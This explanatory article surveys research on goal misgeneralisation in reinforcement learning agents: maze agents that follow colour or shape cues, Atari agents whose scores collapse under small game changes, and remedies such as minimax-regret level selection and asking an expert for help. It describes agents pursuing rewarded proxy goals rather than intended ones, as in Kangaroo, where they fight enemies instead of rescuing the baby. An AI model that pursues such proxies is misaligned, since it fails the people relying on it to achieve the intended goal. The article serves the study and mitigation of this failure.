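It is harder to predict which feature an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, which they attribute to their convolutional networks. They trained only one agent for each training sequence, all with the same algorithm. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more for an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so the type of network can't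 be the whole explanation.

### Small changes to familiar games and objects

An agent can rely on accidental features of its training environment without anyone noticing until those features change. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. Many of the changes make the game easier or affect only its colours. These are the scores of three standard agents on the original game and the altered one, without further training:

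| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

The altered games are still playable. In *HackAtari* (2024), agents trained on altered versions learned to master them. Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version. The participants' average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. They always played the altered version last, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

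Most of these collapses aren't clear cases of goal misgeneralisation. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the paddle. When the paddle stopped, they lost the information they needed to return the ball. This is a loss of skill caused by reliance on a cue, and the agents' goal may still have been to win the point. The failure in Kangaroo is closer to pursuing a wrong goal. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritise fighting enemies, and the altered game has none. However, the original game awards points for punching monkeys, so the agents were pursuing something they had been rewarded for.

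Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images coped well with new colours, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed.

In *ASPECT*, an agent in a three-dimensional world learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball. The researchers then made a yellow toy duck the target and the blue box the object to avoid. Out of ten attempts, the agent picked up the box 8.2 times on average and the duck 2.8 times. It could still navigate and pick things up, but it mostly pursued its old target. The reward had changed and the agent had no information about the change, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense.

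Their remedy leaves the policy unchanged and alters its input images. A language model receives a description of the scene and both tasks, and rewrites the description so that the duck becomes a blue box and the box becomes a green ball. An image generator then draws the revised scene for the old policy. With this method, the agent picked up the duck 8.4 times and the box 0.2 times. However, someone has to state the new goal, and the scene descriptions in the main tests came from accurate sensor data.

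### Training on levels that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. But if these levels are rare, ordinary training may not give them enough weight. Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner can still average 0.99, and training may not improve it further.

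In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose training on the levels with the highest regret, meaning the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of almost 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the teacher will keep choosing such levels until the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of the same levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

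In three grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the intended goal only when it differed from the substitute goal in enough of those levels. The threshold was about 10 per cent in two of the worlds and about 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. ACCEL, which edits high-regret levels to make new ones, worked in all three worlds even when the goals differed in only one level in 100,000, but it needed a program that calculated the exact regret.

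When ACCEL estimated regret from the agent's own best scores, it did worse than random selection in the world with keys and chests. Agents seldom scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated how much better they could do. Choosing levels by learnability might also miss the important ones, because learnability is zero for any level the agent never solves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach for goal misgeneralisation.

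Regret can't reveal the problem if no available level separates the goals. In this case, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create levels that did. The reward must also be correct in those unusual situations, which designers are least likely to have considered.

### Better rewards and requests for guidance

Agents still need varied levels when rewards are more informative, because extra rewards can teach the intended goal only where it leads to different behaviour from the unintended one. A bonus for every step towards the coin would speed up learning, but as long as the coin is at the right end, the agent would get the same bonus for running right. A penalty for collecting useless keys would have no effect in levels where every key opens a chest.

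An agent could instead ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do. This could help when designers can't produce the right training levels, but the agent has to recognise that something is wrong. A CoinRun level with a moved coin contains only familiar objects, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar images could easily miss the change.

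Designers can also state the goal in words, an approach Starace explored in 2023. This works only if the agent has learned to act on the words. The robot model π0.5, for example, mostly failed to follow new instructions in familiar scenes.
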